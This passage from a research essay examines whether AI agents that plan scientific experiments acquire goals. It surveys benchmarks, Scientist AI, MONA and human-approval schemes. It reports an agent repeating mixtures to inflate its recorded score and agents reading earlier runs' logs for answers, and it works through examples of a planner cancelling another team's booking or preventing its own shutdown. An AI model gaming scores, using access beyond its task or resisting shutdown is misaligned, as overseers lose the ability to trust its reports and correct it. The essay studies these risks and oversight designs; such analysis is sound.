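The targets came from random mixtures and the model didn't know that it was mixing dyes, so it could only have matched them this quickly by using the readings. This is good evidence that not all language models are as insensitive to results as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. The result doesn't show how Opus 5 would do on the shuffled gene data, where there are thousands of options and remembered biology is useful.

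The comparison with Bayesian optimisation is less conclusive. The Bayesian program began with 12 random mixtures and only started choosing them at the thirteenth. By then, Opus had matched two of the three targets. Opus started more systematically, testing equal parts of all four liquids and then each liquid alone. After that it mostly fitted straight lines and simple curves. Some of its lead may therefore come from better first mixtures, which a Bayesian program could also use. Each method had only one run per target, and on the second target Bayesian optimisation ended with about half of Opus's error (0.0040 against 0.0081).

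Once Opus judged that the remaining error was mostly noise, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to get a luckier reading, which would improve the recorded score but not the mixture. On the third target, it ran simulations to work out how best to do this.

Another approach is to make remembered facts misleading. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) does this with five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. Its system, Albert, uses a language model in several roles. An explorer takes the first readings, a theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a director chooses what to test and when to stop, and a technician runs the experiments.

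GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither found more than three of the five rules. These models can discover some rules they could not have memorised, but their success varies greatly between worlds.

The scoring is generous because it counts only the best of three runs and doesn't penalise false rules. A model with a 30% chance of solving a world in one run has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three, but a scientist who runs the model only once has just a 30% chance of getting a solution. A model that reports three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one that reports only the three true ones.

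In early runs, some agents also tried to read the logs of previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from one another so that agents couldn't take answers from old logs instead of finding them by experiment.

### Planning, memory or many attempts?

Shuffling results tests whether a model uses feedback, while hiding the subject tests whether it uses background knowledge. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, looked for both influences in one task, in which a language model chose settings for adapting neural networks that solve physics equations. The model's first choice, made before it saw any scores, was already close to the best that random search found, so background knowledge helped. When the researchers swapped the scores of earlier trials, the next choice changed in every case they tested. Rewriting the scores without changing their values had no comparable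 effect.

This shows that scores affected the model's choices, but not that the choices improved. Gupta and colleagues counted hits, which is a stricter test of whether the results were useful. A model could respond to every result and pass Chan and Mora Jimenez's test, yet find no more hits than it would with shuffled data. Edwards and colleagues describe the research on this question as conflicting.

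None of this shows that a model plans ahead in the technical sense, which means comparing sequences of experiments. *LLM-AutoSciLab* chooses one experiment at a time, so its gains don't depend on lookahead. Opus 5 began each colour search with the same five mixtures, but it could have recalled them from memory. In Wen and Liu's alloy search, the successful agents found most of their good designs in the last two rounds. They could have planned to explore first, or they could just have a habit of testing widely before narrowing down.

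The biologist's two genes would make a cleaner test, because the right choice depends on how many experiments she has left. She should run the assay if she has one, but read both genes if she has two. Researchers could give an agent this problem under invented names, and vary the number of experiments and the rule that connects the genes to the trait. An agent that switches correctly between the assay and the genes each time is taking later experiments into account, while one that always reads both genes may have learned a habit.

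An agent can also look skilled because it ran more experiments. In another of ARIA's tests, agents adjusted 40 ingredients of an imaginary alloy, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. Among agents that could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. A ranking based only on material quality would leave out the number of experiments. Rowstron and Chadha also found surprisingly little benefit from letting agents write code or keep notes on strategy between runs.

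A model with low fees can cost more overall if it needs more experiments. In Wen and Liu's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.38 in model fees per successful search, and Astra cost $14.63. But Luna needed 3.6 attempts per success and Astra needed 1.4, and in a real laboratory each attempt would use up a full set of experiments. If those experiments cost more than about $6 per attempt, Astra is cheaper overall. The laboratory would also need a way to recognise which of Luna's attempts had succeeded, which a benchmark does automatically.

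### Who chose the question?

The agents in these tests had different amounts of freedom, but people set the question in every case.

| System | What people decided | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-driven robot in *Labference* | The protocol and the target weight | Which weight to move next |
| Claude Opus 5 in Qin and colleagues' laboratory | The target, the liquids, the total volume, the measurements and the 48-mixture limit | Each mixture and how to analyse the readings |
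| Agents tested by Wen and Liu | The objective, the possible designs and the budget | Which designs to test and how to rank the others |
| Albert, by Rowstron and Chadha | The world, its instruments and the task of finding its rules | The hypotheses, the experiments and when to stop |

The evidence from the robot supports only the claim that it can carry out a protocol. The evidence from the other three supports the claim that they can choose experiments to answer a question they are given. Albert comes closest to choosing questions because it decides which hypotheses to test, but someone else defined its task, and the task has a known answer.

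These tests can be scored because their answers are already known. If an agent chose its own question, people would have to judge whether the answer was worth having, and they might disagree or need years to find out. The agent could also do well by choosing questions that are easy to answer. A high score for choosing experiments doesn't show whether an agent would do this, because someone has already decided that the question in the test matters.

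## Why do some researchers argue that effective science requires goals?

In all of those tests, people set the question and the agent worked on it. Some researchers doubt that this division of labor can last as systems take on harder science. They argue that whatever makes a system good at research will also give it goals, or make it as dangerous as if it had them. The best-known arguments start from the benefits of choosing one's own data, the need to overcome surprises, and the search for plans that work.

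The argument that effective science requires goals has to show that a system that plans experiments also has goals about the world, meaning preferences that steer it across situations. Fears about losing control of AI usually depend on a further claim, that these goals lead to instrumental aims, such as getting money or equipment or not being switched off, which help with almost any goal. A system could plan experiments well without having such goals or instrumental aims.

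### Tools and agents

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide. He called such a system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. In science, a tool might predict which molecules would make useful drugs and leave the trials to doctors.

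Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents. The part of the argument that concerns learning runs roughly as follows:

1. Some data teach a system more than others.
2. A system that chooses what to measure, and how much computation to spend on each problem, can get better data and waste less effort.
3. Where choosing doesn't help, the system can stop choosing and just predict.

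Therefore the best agent will do at least as well as the best tool, and often better.

Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when its choices help and enough time to benefit from exploration. Real programs don't always meet these conditions. Rohr and colleagues' catalyst program could do far worse than random choice when its selection rule didn't suit its aim. An ideal agent would have switched to random choice, but this program had no way to detect that random choice would do better.

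The argument also defines agency very broadly. Gwern counts as agents a neural network that concentrates on part of an image and a program that picks its own training examples. By that standard the chemist's halving routine is an agent too, because it chooses each temperature. The battery and catalyst searches showed that choosing data has advantages, but those advantages are no evidence that a system needs preferences outside its task. The system also does not have to run the experiments itself. If a chemist carries out every experiment that a tool recommends, the tool gets the same data as an agent would.

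However, the chemist may be too slow, which is the basis of Gwern's economic argument. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, faster software can at most double the speed of trading. In a laboratory, the effect of human delay depends on how long the experiments take. PoLARIS averaged six minutes per experiment, so a person who took another six minutes to approve each one would double the length of the search. For a five-day synthesis, the same six minutes would add less than 0.1%. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest where experiments are quick, although a chemist can often approve a range of settings before such a search begins.

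The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that agents and tools are specialised for different jobs. He accepted that agents are useful and that people need not always stay in the loop. But he argued that the best way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict static data (data that nobody selects in response to the model's progress). He described GPT-3.5 as a predictor that took 99.9% of the computation, plus a light adapter that turned it into a useful chatbot.

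Training practice has since moved away from that description, and developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily after the prediction stage. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers had raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%. Reinforcement learning was more than a light adapter here, but the model started with abilities it had learned from static text, and DeepSeek chose the problems. The result shows that learning from rewards is valuable, which is only part of what Gwern claims. Edwards and colleagues' gene searches also did best when they combined biology recalled from text with a network trained partly by rewards.

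Training a model only to predict does not rule out goal-directed behaviour either. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate agents. A model that learns to continue the writing of people with goals can produce plans like theirs when asked.

### What it means to want a result

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, defines wanting by behaviour alone. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but whatever was going on inside it, people might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

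Soares argues that difficult real-world projects run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that reliably completes them must keep returning to the same target after each one. This persistence is what wanting means in the behavioural sense. He concludes that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to get good at long and difficult tasks without wanting things more. He treats wanting as a matter of degree, and notes that chess programs already want checkmate in a limited way.

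Some evidence links adaptability to success on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability and their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks. The result is preliminary, and better models may simply do better at both. It also doesn't show whether an agent that adapts well keeps the same goal from one day to the next.

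A-Lab's planning software, ARROWS³, illustrates the difference. It kept pursuing a calcium iron phosphate after its first recipes did poorly, so in a weak behavioural sense it had the goal of making that compound. But once A-Lab moved on to the next compound, ARROWS³ pursued that one just as persistently, because its targets came from a list that people had supplied.

Paul Christiano, who also researches how to keep AI under human control, made a similar objection in the comments on the post. A system may be very good at answering the question "which action would produce the most X?" To test whether it wants X, somebody can ask about Y instead. If it answers equally well, people can control what it pursues by changing the question. Christiano pointed out that language-model agents already work around obstacles in this way. Arguments about the danger of AI also require an aim that people can't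 control or can't detect by testing.

Another commenter replied that a want is still a want if people can see and change it, and that whether they can is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the definition. But Soares goes on to say that a system skilled at removing obstacles would treat a person who tries to shut it down as one more obstacle. That follows only if the system keeps its target when the person tries to change it.

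Soares suggests how such a target could arise. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. When they invented birth control, it became clear that they had never been aiming to pass on their genes. A trained AI might likewise pursue things that were only correlated with success in training. Soares says he offers even less argument for this claim than for the link between wanting things and carrying out long tasks.

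Christiano also expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want the reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied it. On this view, variety in training matters more than the length of the tasks. If he is right, a planner trained only to locate a leak would be less likely to develop unintended goals than a general assistant trained with rewards on thousands of unrelated jobs, even if the assistant never planned more than an hour ahead.

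### Asking again after every result

A person can also manage the long project herself. Suppose the chemist enters her results each evening and asks a program which experiment would be most informative. Over six months, she and the program repeatedly overcome obstacles and return to the same question. The pair wants an answer in the behavioural sense, but only the chemist needs to remember the question from one day to the next.

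Soares had anticipated part of this objection in an earlier comment. He argued that nobody can ask a system for a complete research plan in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible result, and a surprising result may call for a hypothesis that the plan didn't include. The system therefore has to see the results as they arrive. He argued that if people pass on the results and receive one action at a time, they may not understand why the system chose each action, and that calling the system an oracle doesn't make them safer.

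Commenters on the 2023 post replied that asking many times is not obviously different from asking once. Whether the program has a long-term target of its own then depends largely on how its developers trained it. If they reward it for the success of six-month projects, it may learn to give whatever daily advice leads to that success, including advice that manages the chemist. If raters instead judge each hour's work by how promising it looks, the program is more likely to learn to impress the raters. That is also a flaw, but it gives the program less reason to aim for results months away.

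Rating each hour separately could make the program a worse scientist, because raters may mark down a step whose value only becomes clear later. For example, the biologist's first gene reading gives no information about her trait by itself, so a rater looking only for immediate progress would not approve it, though one who understood the two-gene rule would. Nobody in the thread had evidence of how much this would harm real research. One commenter compared the arrangement to a company in which a short-sighted employee follows a manager who thinks further ahead. Another objected that employees usually want something, even if only to please the boss.

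### Is the search itself dangerous?

In a series of conversations in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two, and they disagreed about whether having a person stand between the system and the world makes much difference. Yudkowsky thought science was harder to make safe than proving theorems, partly because it often involves thinking up experiments. He described this as planning, a search for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses.

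His case against relying on such a search can be set out like this:

1. Some results are so hard to achieve that only a powerful search through possible plans will find a way.
2. A search of that kind ranks plans by where they lead, and has no built-in line between solving the technical problem and manipulating the people involved.
3. A harmful plan does its harm whether a machine carries it out or people do.

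Therefore a system that can find such plans is dangerous even if it only writes them down.

Yudkowsky illustrated the last premise with a system that designs molecular machines. He argued that it would be hardly any safer if a person retyped its DNA sequence into an email than if the system sent the sequence to the laboratory itself. He also imagined a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever signals will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but he argued that people should fear it as much as an AI that wanted paperclips. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the step from planning to goals. If Yudkowsky is right, a strong enough search has the dangerous effects of a goal whether or not anyone would say that the system has one.

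Shah (2022), in a summary of the debate, writes that the argument concerns "high-impact, world-rewriting plans". Yudkowsky himself thought it plausible that a machine could prove theorems better than any human without being an agent. Most searches in self-driving laboratories are far from the case he describes. Wang and colleagues' program chose among 960 reactions, and searching them better could not have led it to manipulate a chemist, because none of the options involved doing so. The second premise starts to apply when a system can compose its own plans from actions such as ordering chemicals, writing code and sending messages.

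Ngo suggested several ways to get the benefits of planning with less danger. For example, a system could write a short, high-level plan and leave the details to people. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in how hard the plan is to find. He argued that people need the system only for plans that are hard to find, and that to find one, the system must work through a great deal of complicated reality. Checking a plan is sometimes much easier than finding it, though. A chemist can often see that a proposed recipe is harmless, and then test it, even if she would never have thought of it. Checking is harder if the plan has hundreds of steps, or if, as with A-Lab's compounds, experts disagree about whether it worked.

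Ngo also proposed a planner that takes a situation and an aim as inputs and returns a plan, without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that this was coherent and that it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce such a planner, and noted that anybody could give it the real world as its situation. His view is closer to Christiano's than it may seem, because both describe a system that is good at planning for whatever aim it receives. Christiano stresses that people can choose the aim, while Yudkowsky stresses that one careless choice would be enough to make the system dangerous.

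Ngo also suggested training a system on experiments that last hours or days, so that it would be unable to stay on task for weeks. Yudkowsky considered such limits sensible but not sufficient. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) but could handle about 4,000. With a similar tenfold increase, a system trained on three-day experiments could work competently for a month. Ngo also found an increase of that size unsurprising. Developers would therefore have to measure how long a system can stay on task, rather than assume that the limit matches its training.

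Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how separable skills are. Ngo argued that evolution shaped human brains for gaining power and hardly at all for science, so a network trained on science could be much better at science than at gaining power. Yudkowsky answered that a system that drives a red car well can also drive a blue one, and he expected that a system able to design advanced technology could likewise outwit people. But he conceded that a system that only analysed data from a particle collider it hadn't run would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Part of the difference is that active science involves choosing experiments.

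In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo points to games such as chess, which narrow programs mastered with far less general ability than people had expected. In another conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether the same would be true of research. Ngo expected AI to do research better than people at the 10th percentile of intelligence before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky expected narrow systems to fall short of even that level, and did not count rearranging known arguments as science.

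Claude Opus 5's success at matching hidden dye mixtures gives some support to Ngo's view. But Opus is a broad model, so its success provides little evidence about narrow ones, and matching dyes is very different from the plans that worried Yudkowsky.

### From planning to resources and shutdown

A planner can acquire an instrumental aim that its objective doesn't mention. Suppose a program gains one bit of information a day from one instrument, and could double that rate by spending two days securing a second, during which it would gain nothing. Over a campaign of T days, it gains T bits with one instrument, or 2(T − 2) bits if it secures the second first. Securing the second instrument would lower the total from 3 bits to 2 with three days left, but raise it from 30 bits to 56 with 30 days left. This is harmless if the program can secure the instrument only by asking the chemist, but if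 it can cancel another team's booking, doing so would also serve its objective.

The same arithmetic applies to switching the program off. Suppose the chemist intends to stop the program after ten days, and the program could use one day to prevent this. Interfering lowers the program's total from 10 bits to 9 if its objective counts only the first ten days, but raises it from 10 bits to 29 if its objective counts 30 days.

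A long horizon produces either result only if the objective is also broad enough for more time or equipment to be useful. A program that has to find one reaction's failure temperature to within a degree may be finished after six runs, with no use for another instrument or another month, while one that has to make progress in catalysis never finishes. A program that can change only the temperature of one reactor also can't book instruments or interfere with a switch, and its model of the experiment probably contains neither. But restricting what a program can do doesn't change what it would prefer to do. If its objective is broad and its model covers the whole laboratory, it may have a reason to use the booking system once someone gives it access.

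Shen and Huan's leak-finding vehicle planned over the whole campaign, the longest horizon its task allowed. But its objective covered only the location of the leak and a penalty for moving, and its only actions were movements within a square. Better planning made it better at finding the leak but gave it no reason to pursue any other goal.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, discuss systems at the other extreme, which they call long-term planning agents. Such an agent prefers the plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. If the goal is to maximise reward, and people can withhold it, a capable enough agent has an incentive to take control of whatever supplies the reward. Taking control requires effort at the start, so it is worthwhile only if the agent takes a long enough period afterwards into account.

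They also argue that testing can't make such agents safe. Good behaviour proves little if the test gives the agent no real chance to escape control, and a test that does give it a chance is dangerous. They recommend that governments prevent developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Their argument is strongest for a system that maximises long-run reward, can model the people around it and can act on them. A system trained with rewards may instead learn several aims that limit each other, as a reviewer of Soares's post pointed out. For example, an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict.

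Agents can also cause trouble without a long plan or a lasting goal. Some of the agents in Rowstron and Chadha's simulated worlds tried to read the logs of earlier attempts, which required only access to the files and a task they could complete with the answers in them.

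## Can an AI support experimental science without goals of its own?

A chemist can ask a program which experiment to run and then run it herself. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wants to train the program to have no preference about what happens next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI, and Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing it. The system is unfinished, so the case for it rests mainly on arguments.

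### Three pillars of agency

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three properties to escape human control:

- Affordances are the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent she is.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.

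Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness are each a matter of degree, and Scientist AI's proposers claim that removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has few affordances because it only answers questions, and its training aims to leave it with no goal-directedness. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a goal to persist.

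A simple classifier illustrates how Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness. Suppose half of all reactions of some type fail. A program trained with the usual logarithmic score will predict a 50% chance of failure. If its developers count every failure twice in the score, it will predict 67%. Bengio and colleagues say that the second program has a preference and the first does not. By the same test, a chess engine is goal-directed, although its objective is limited to the game. The term therefore covers narrow objectives as well as goals that guide a system across situations.

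### Choosing experiments in the 2025 design

Scientist AI has a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories to explain the data and gives each a probability. The inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Before any data arrive, a theory's probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

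The chemist who wanted to know why her reaction fails in the heat had two theories: the solvent boils away, or the catalyst breaks down. To help her decide between them, the 2025 design would work roughly like this:

1. An experiment generator proposes a candidate, such as a run at higher pressure.
2. The program draws a theory from its current probabilities, simulates a result and calculates the information gained.
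3. From many such cases, a neural network learns to estimate an experiment's expected information gain from its description.
4. The generator learns to propose experiments more often the higher their estimated gain.
5. People carry out the chosen experiment or simulate it, add the result to the data, and start again.

Suppose the reaction has a 95% chance of working at higher pressure if the solvent is to blame and a 5% chance if the catalyst is. If the two theories are equally probable, the pressure run would yield an expected 0.71 bits of information. Suppose two other candidate experiments would yield 0.19 and 0.10 bits. A generator that samples experiments in proportion to their expected gain would propose the pressure run 71% of the time. Sampling lowers the average gain from 0.71 to 0.55 bits, but it gives the chemist a varied list to choose from.

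The procedure scores one experiment at a time, so any longer plan has to come from people. For example, it would assign no value to building a better instrument unless somebody entered the instrument and its first use as a single design.

The generator passes part of the test for neutrality. Swapping the names of the two theories would not change the scores, so they don't favour either theory. But the generator ranks experiments that would settle which theory is true above those that would not.

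### Two theories and no deciding experiment

In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system without even that preference. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system only averages their predictions. It has no drive to find an experiment that would decide between them and, according to the overview, users have no channel for giving it one.

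For the chemist, this means that when she asks whether higher pressure would save the reaction, the system answers "50%" until somebody supplies new evidence. This answer reflects the available evidence, but stopping there can be expensive. Suppose a pressurised plant would earn $1 million if the solvent theory is right and lose $1 million if it is wrong. At 50%, building the plant would earn nothing on average. If she first runs a conclusive test for $1,000 and builds only if the result is favourable, she gains $499,000 on average after paying for the test. If the system never suggests the test, she has to think of it herself.

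She can still get the suggestion by asking the system two more questions, how probable success at higher pressure is if the solvent theory is true and how probable it is if the catalyst theory is true. A few lines of ordinary code can calculate the 0.71 bits from the answers, 95% and 5%, then do the same for every experiment on her list and rank them. The system that supplied the probabilities has no preference between experiments, and the preference for informative ones is in code that anyone can read.

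LawZero's formal safety paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires only the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, to be free of goals. Any agency the wider system needs goes into separate code that people have checked, or into human procedures. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training may reward it for the effects of its answers. Any effects that people later observe can be included as ordinary records in the data for a future training run.

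The two accounts are compatible if they describe different components, a neutral Predictor and an experiment chooser outside it. They conflict if "Scientist AI" means the whole system, because the 2025 version contains a network trained to favour informative experiments, while according to the 2026 overview the system has no such drive.

Training a component to choose experiments also raises a problem. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a trained component that selects tools should be judged successful only if it brings the answer closer to the ideal answer given the existing data. That rule suits a database search or a longer calculation, but a new experiment changes the data and therefore the ideal answer. The rule would give a chooser no incentive to propose experiments. The formula in readable code avoids the problem because it needs no training.

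### Tampering with the source of information

The easiest way for an information-seeking system to get information may be to interfere with what it is measuring. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that their system could do this when it designs real experiments.

Suppose a batch of catalyst has an even chance of passing next week's inspection, and a program scores actions by how much they reveal about the outcome. A test that is wrong one time in twenty yields 0.71 bits of information. Spoiling the batch yields a full bit, because the program can then be certain the batch will fail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a similar example, in which a footballer who has to predict his team's result can predict a defeat and then throw the match.

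Spoiling the batch helps the program only because the unknown is a future event that the program can change. The 2025 design is instead meant to gain information about theories. No experiment can change whether this catalyst breaks down at 124 °C, so a program using that design can't gain in the same way.

The program could also corrupt the readings. If it jams the pressure sensor so that it always reads "normal", the reading will be the same under every theory, so a program that models the jammed sensor correctly will score this action at zero bits. The danger returns if developers reward a program for how far its beliefs actually move, or for the number of surprising results in a file it can edit, because it could then earn the reward with invented data. The 2025 design avoids this too, as long as the chooser learns only from simulated results.

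As a further precaution, Bengio and colleagues propose that people exclude experiments that involve tampering. They would also have the system answer as if its own computations were outside the world it describes, so that no plan can involve altering its code. A second copy of the system can also check proposed experiments for danger.

Excluding tampering is easy when a person has written the list of experiments, as with the technician's tests, but much harder when a program composes experiments in free text. Recalibrating a sensor and diverting a sample are ordinary laboratory work in one context and interference in another, so somebody has to decide which actions count as tampering. The other precaution can make answers less accurate, because the system's advice does affect the laboratory. The 2025 paper also warns that if an imagined world contradicts the data outright, the probabilities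 are undefined and any answer would count as correct.

### The safety case and its limits

The 2026 paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated false answers, such as repeatedly rating dangerous steps as safe. They group possible Predictors by how closely they match the ideal answers, and prove that

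chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but the values of R and C are hard to justify. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because few patterns of error would add up to a harmful plan, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards such a plan. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly. Testers could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that the value is right.

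The argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero's statement about the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, and larger agents built around the Predictor as outside the argument's scope. LawZero is now working on such agents. An automated laboratory would be one, so the safety case does not yet cover the use that matters most for experimental science.

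### What the critics say

Critics object that a system that can't seek out data will always lag behind one that can. Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that the system as a whole can gather information even though the Predictor doesn't try to. Their reply shows that such a system is possible, but not that it would keep up.

Some evidence from working laboratories supports them. In the battery search, a statistical model predicted how long each battery would last, and a short, readable formula chose the next charging schedules. But some of the best results came from systems trained to choose experiments. The network that Edwards and colleagues used in their gene searches learned from rewards for finding hits, and Shen and Huan's vehicle learned to move before the leak began because its training rewarded whole campaigns. A laboratory that allowed only readable formulas would lose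 some of that performance or have to compute the lookahead again for every decision.

Another criticism is that nobody can learn causes without acting. Suppose the chemist has always stirred faster when she raised the temperature. No program could work out from her records whether heat or stirring makes the reaction fail, but one hot run with slow stirring could show which it is.

This is a good reason for somebody to do the experiment, but it doesn't have to be the Predictor. The Predictor can learn from experiments that other people designed, and in the 2026 paper its data are expected to include medical studies and replicated measurements. Where no one has done the right experiment, it should report high uncertainty. Even so, the paper's argument for accuracy rests on the assumption that as data accumulate, they reveal more about the true causes. The Predictor does nothing to make this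 happen, so people or other software have to.

Critics also worry that a very capable system, asked how to cure cancer, might honestly answer with a plan whose first step is to build a dangerous agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, following the answer, and reporting what happened.

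LawZero's main protection is a guardrail, which estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm compared with withholding it. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop public users from asking what an agent would do. The chemist could then ask how much a run would tell her, but not what an expert would try next.

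A more basic doubt is whether the system will work at all. The 2025 paper notes that researchers had tried its methods for generating theories only in particular domains, on theories short enough for a fairly small neural network to write. How well the methods would scale was still unknown.

### Narrow services

Other proposals leave the programs' objectives in place and limit how much each program does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could become as capable as people in every field without any single general agent. He expected a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task and delivering a result.

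In a laboratory, one service might propose hypotheses, another rank experiments, a third schedule the instruments and a fourth analyse the readings. Each could have an objective, and some could plan, but none would need a goal for the project as a whole. A-Lab is an early example, with separate programs for choosing recipes, analysing X-ray patterns and correcting failed syntheses.

When the work is divided among separate services, a plan that spans several experiments can be lost. The biologist who needed to read two genes would get no help from a service that ranks single experiments, because the first reading is worth nothing by itself. Either one service has to evaluate pairs of experiments, or she has to see the connection herself. Errors also pass from one service to the next, as they could when A-Lab's analysis misidentified a known mixture as the target.

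In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also suggest that, since most research stays within one field, developers could train narrow systems from a general Scientist AI and give each only the knowledge its field requires. They say that even narrow agents, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot, might be safe enough if their abilities and permitted actions are limited. But they warn that several narrow agents might collude.

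### Short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

Another approach, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), keeps a single agent but changes what it learns to aim for. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's reward for an action includes whatever follows from it later. With MONA, the reward depends only on the action's immediate result and on how promising an overseer thinks the action is for the future, so the agent learns only to take steps that the overseer will approve at the time.

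A program could learn more over a month by first securing a second instrument. If its reward counted all the information it gathered, training would favour securing the instrument, even by cancelling another team's booking. Under MONA, the reward for cancelling doesn't include the information gathered later, so the program gains nothing by cancelling if the overseer disapproves.

The same method can teach the program useful foresight only if the overseer has that foresight. The program will learn to request the biologist's first gene reading if the overseer sees why it is needed. Otherwise it will learn to run the assay. Training can't teach it a long plan whose early steps look pointless to everyone, and some of the most valuable research plans may be like that.

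The MONA paper reports tests on language models in two-step tasks and on an agent in a simple simulated world where it could tamper with a sensor. Ordinary training produced multi-step plans that earned reward by cheating, and MONA prevented them. None of these tests involved choosing scientific experiments.

### What approval costs

MONA uses approval during training. A laboratory can also require approval during the work, by having people set the objective and check each batch of experiments before it runs. How much this slows the work depends less on how long the checking takes than on how often the equipment has to wait for it.

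Suppose a search needs 120 experiments of six minutes each, about the size and speed of the PoLARIS campaign.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 12 hours |
| Batches of ten, reviewed once a day | 12 | 12 days |
| Batches of 60, reviewed once a day | 2 | 2 days |
| Batches of ten, with a reviewer on hand who takes six minutes | 12 | 13.2 hours |
| One review of the permitted settings, then no interruptions | 1 | 12 hours after approval |

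With daily reviews of ten experiments, the equipment runs for one hour a day and sits idle for 23. Larger batches reduce the waiting, but if the reviewer approves a list of exact settings, the program can't use the first results in a batch to choose the rest. In the chemist's search for a failure temperature, choosing all six runs in advance left an interval about nine times as wide as choosing each run after seeing the previous result.

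Approving a range instead of a list avoids both problems. The chemist decides once that any temperature from 60 to 124 °C is acceptable at normal pressure, and the program halves the interval without asking again. This works when she can judge the whole range in advance, but not when a combination of settings she hasn't thought of is dangerous or when the program can write new procedures.

A laboratory can also have a person review only the doubtful cases. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which a Scientist AI predicts the risk of an action, and fixed criteria determine whether the action proceeds, goes to further checks or human approval, or is blocked. If 112 of the 120 experiments can proceed and eight need approval, the equipment can finish the 112 in just over 11 hours and run the other eight after the next day's review. The search takes two days instead of 12, and the reviewer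 has more time for each case. But the reviewer won't see a dangerous experiment if the predictor rates it as safe.

Checking experiments one at a time can also miss a risk that builds up. Suppose each of the 120 raises the odds of a serious accident by 5%, a small enough increase for a reviewer to accept, and the increases multiply. The odds end up about 350 times as high, so a risk of one in 10,000 becomes about 3.4%. Bengio and colleagues (2026) recognise this problem for answers that their guardrail releases, and suggest a total risk budget as one solution. If the laboratory will accept at most a doubling of the odds over the whole search, each experiment can raise them by only about 0.6%.

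Waiting for approval delays slow experiments proportionally much less than fast ones. Twelve syntheses of five days each take 60 days when run one after another, and waiting up to a day for approval before each adds at most 12 days, or a fifth. Under the same rule, a fast droplet platform that runs 120 experiments in 12 hours could need about 120 days, or about 240 times as long.

### Is the whole loop a planner with goals?

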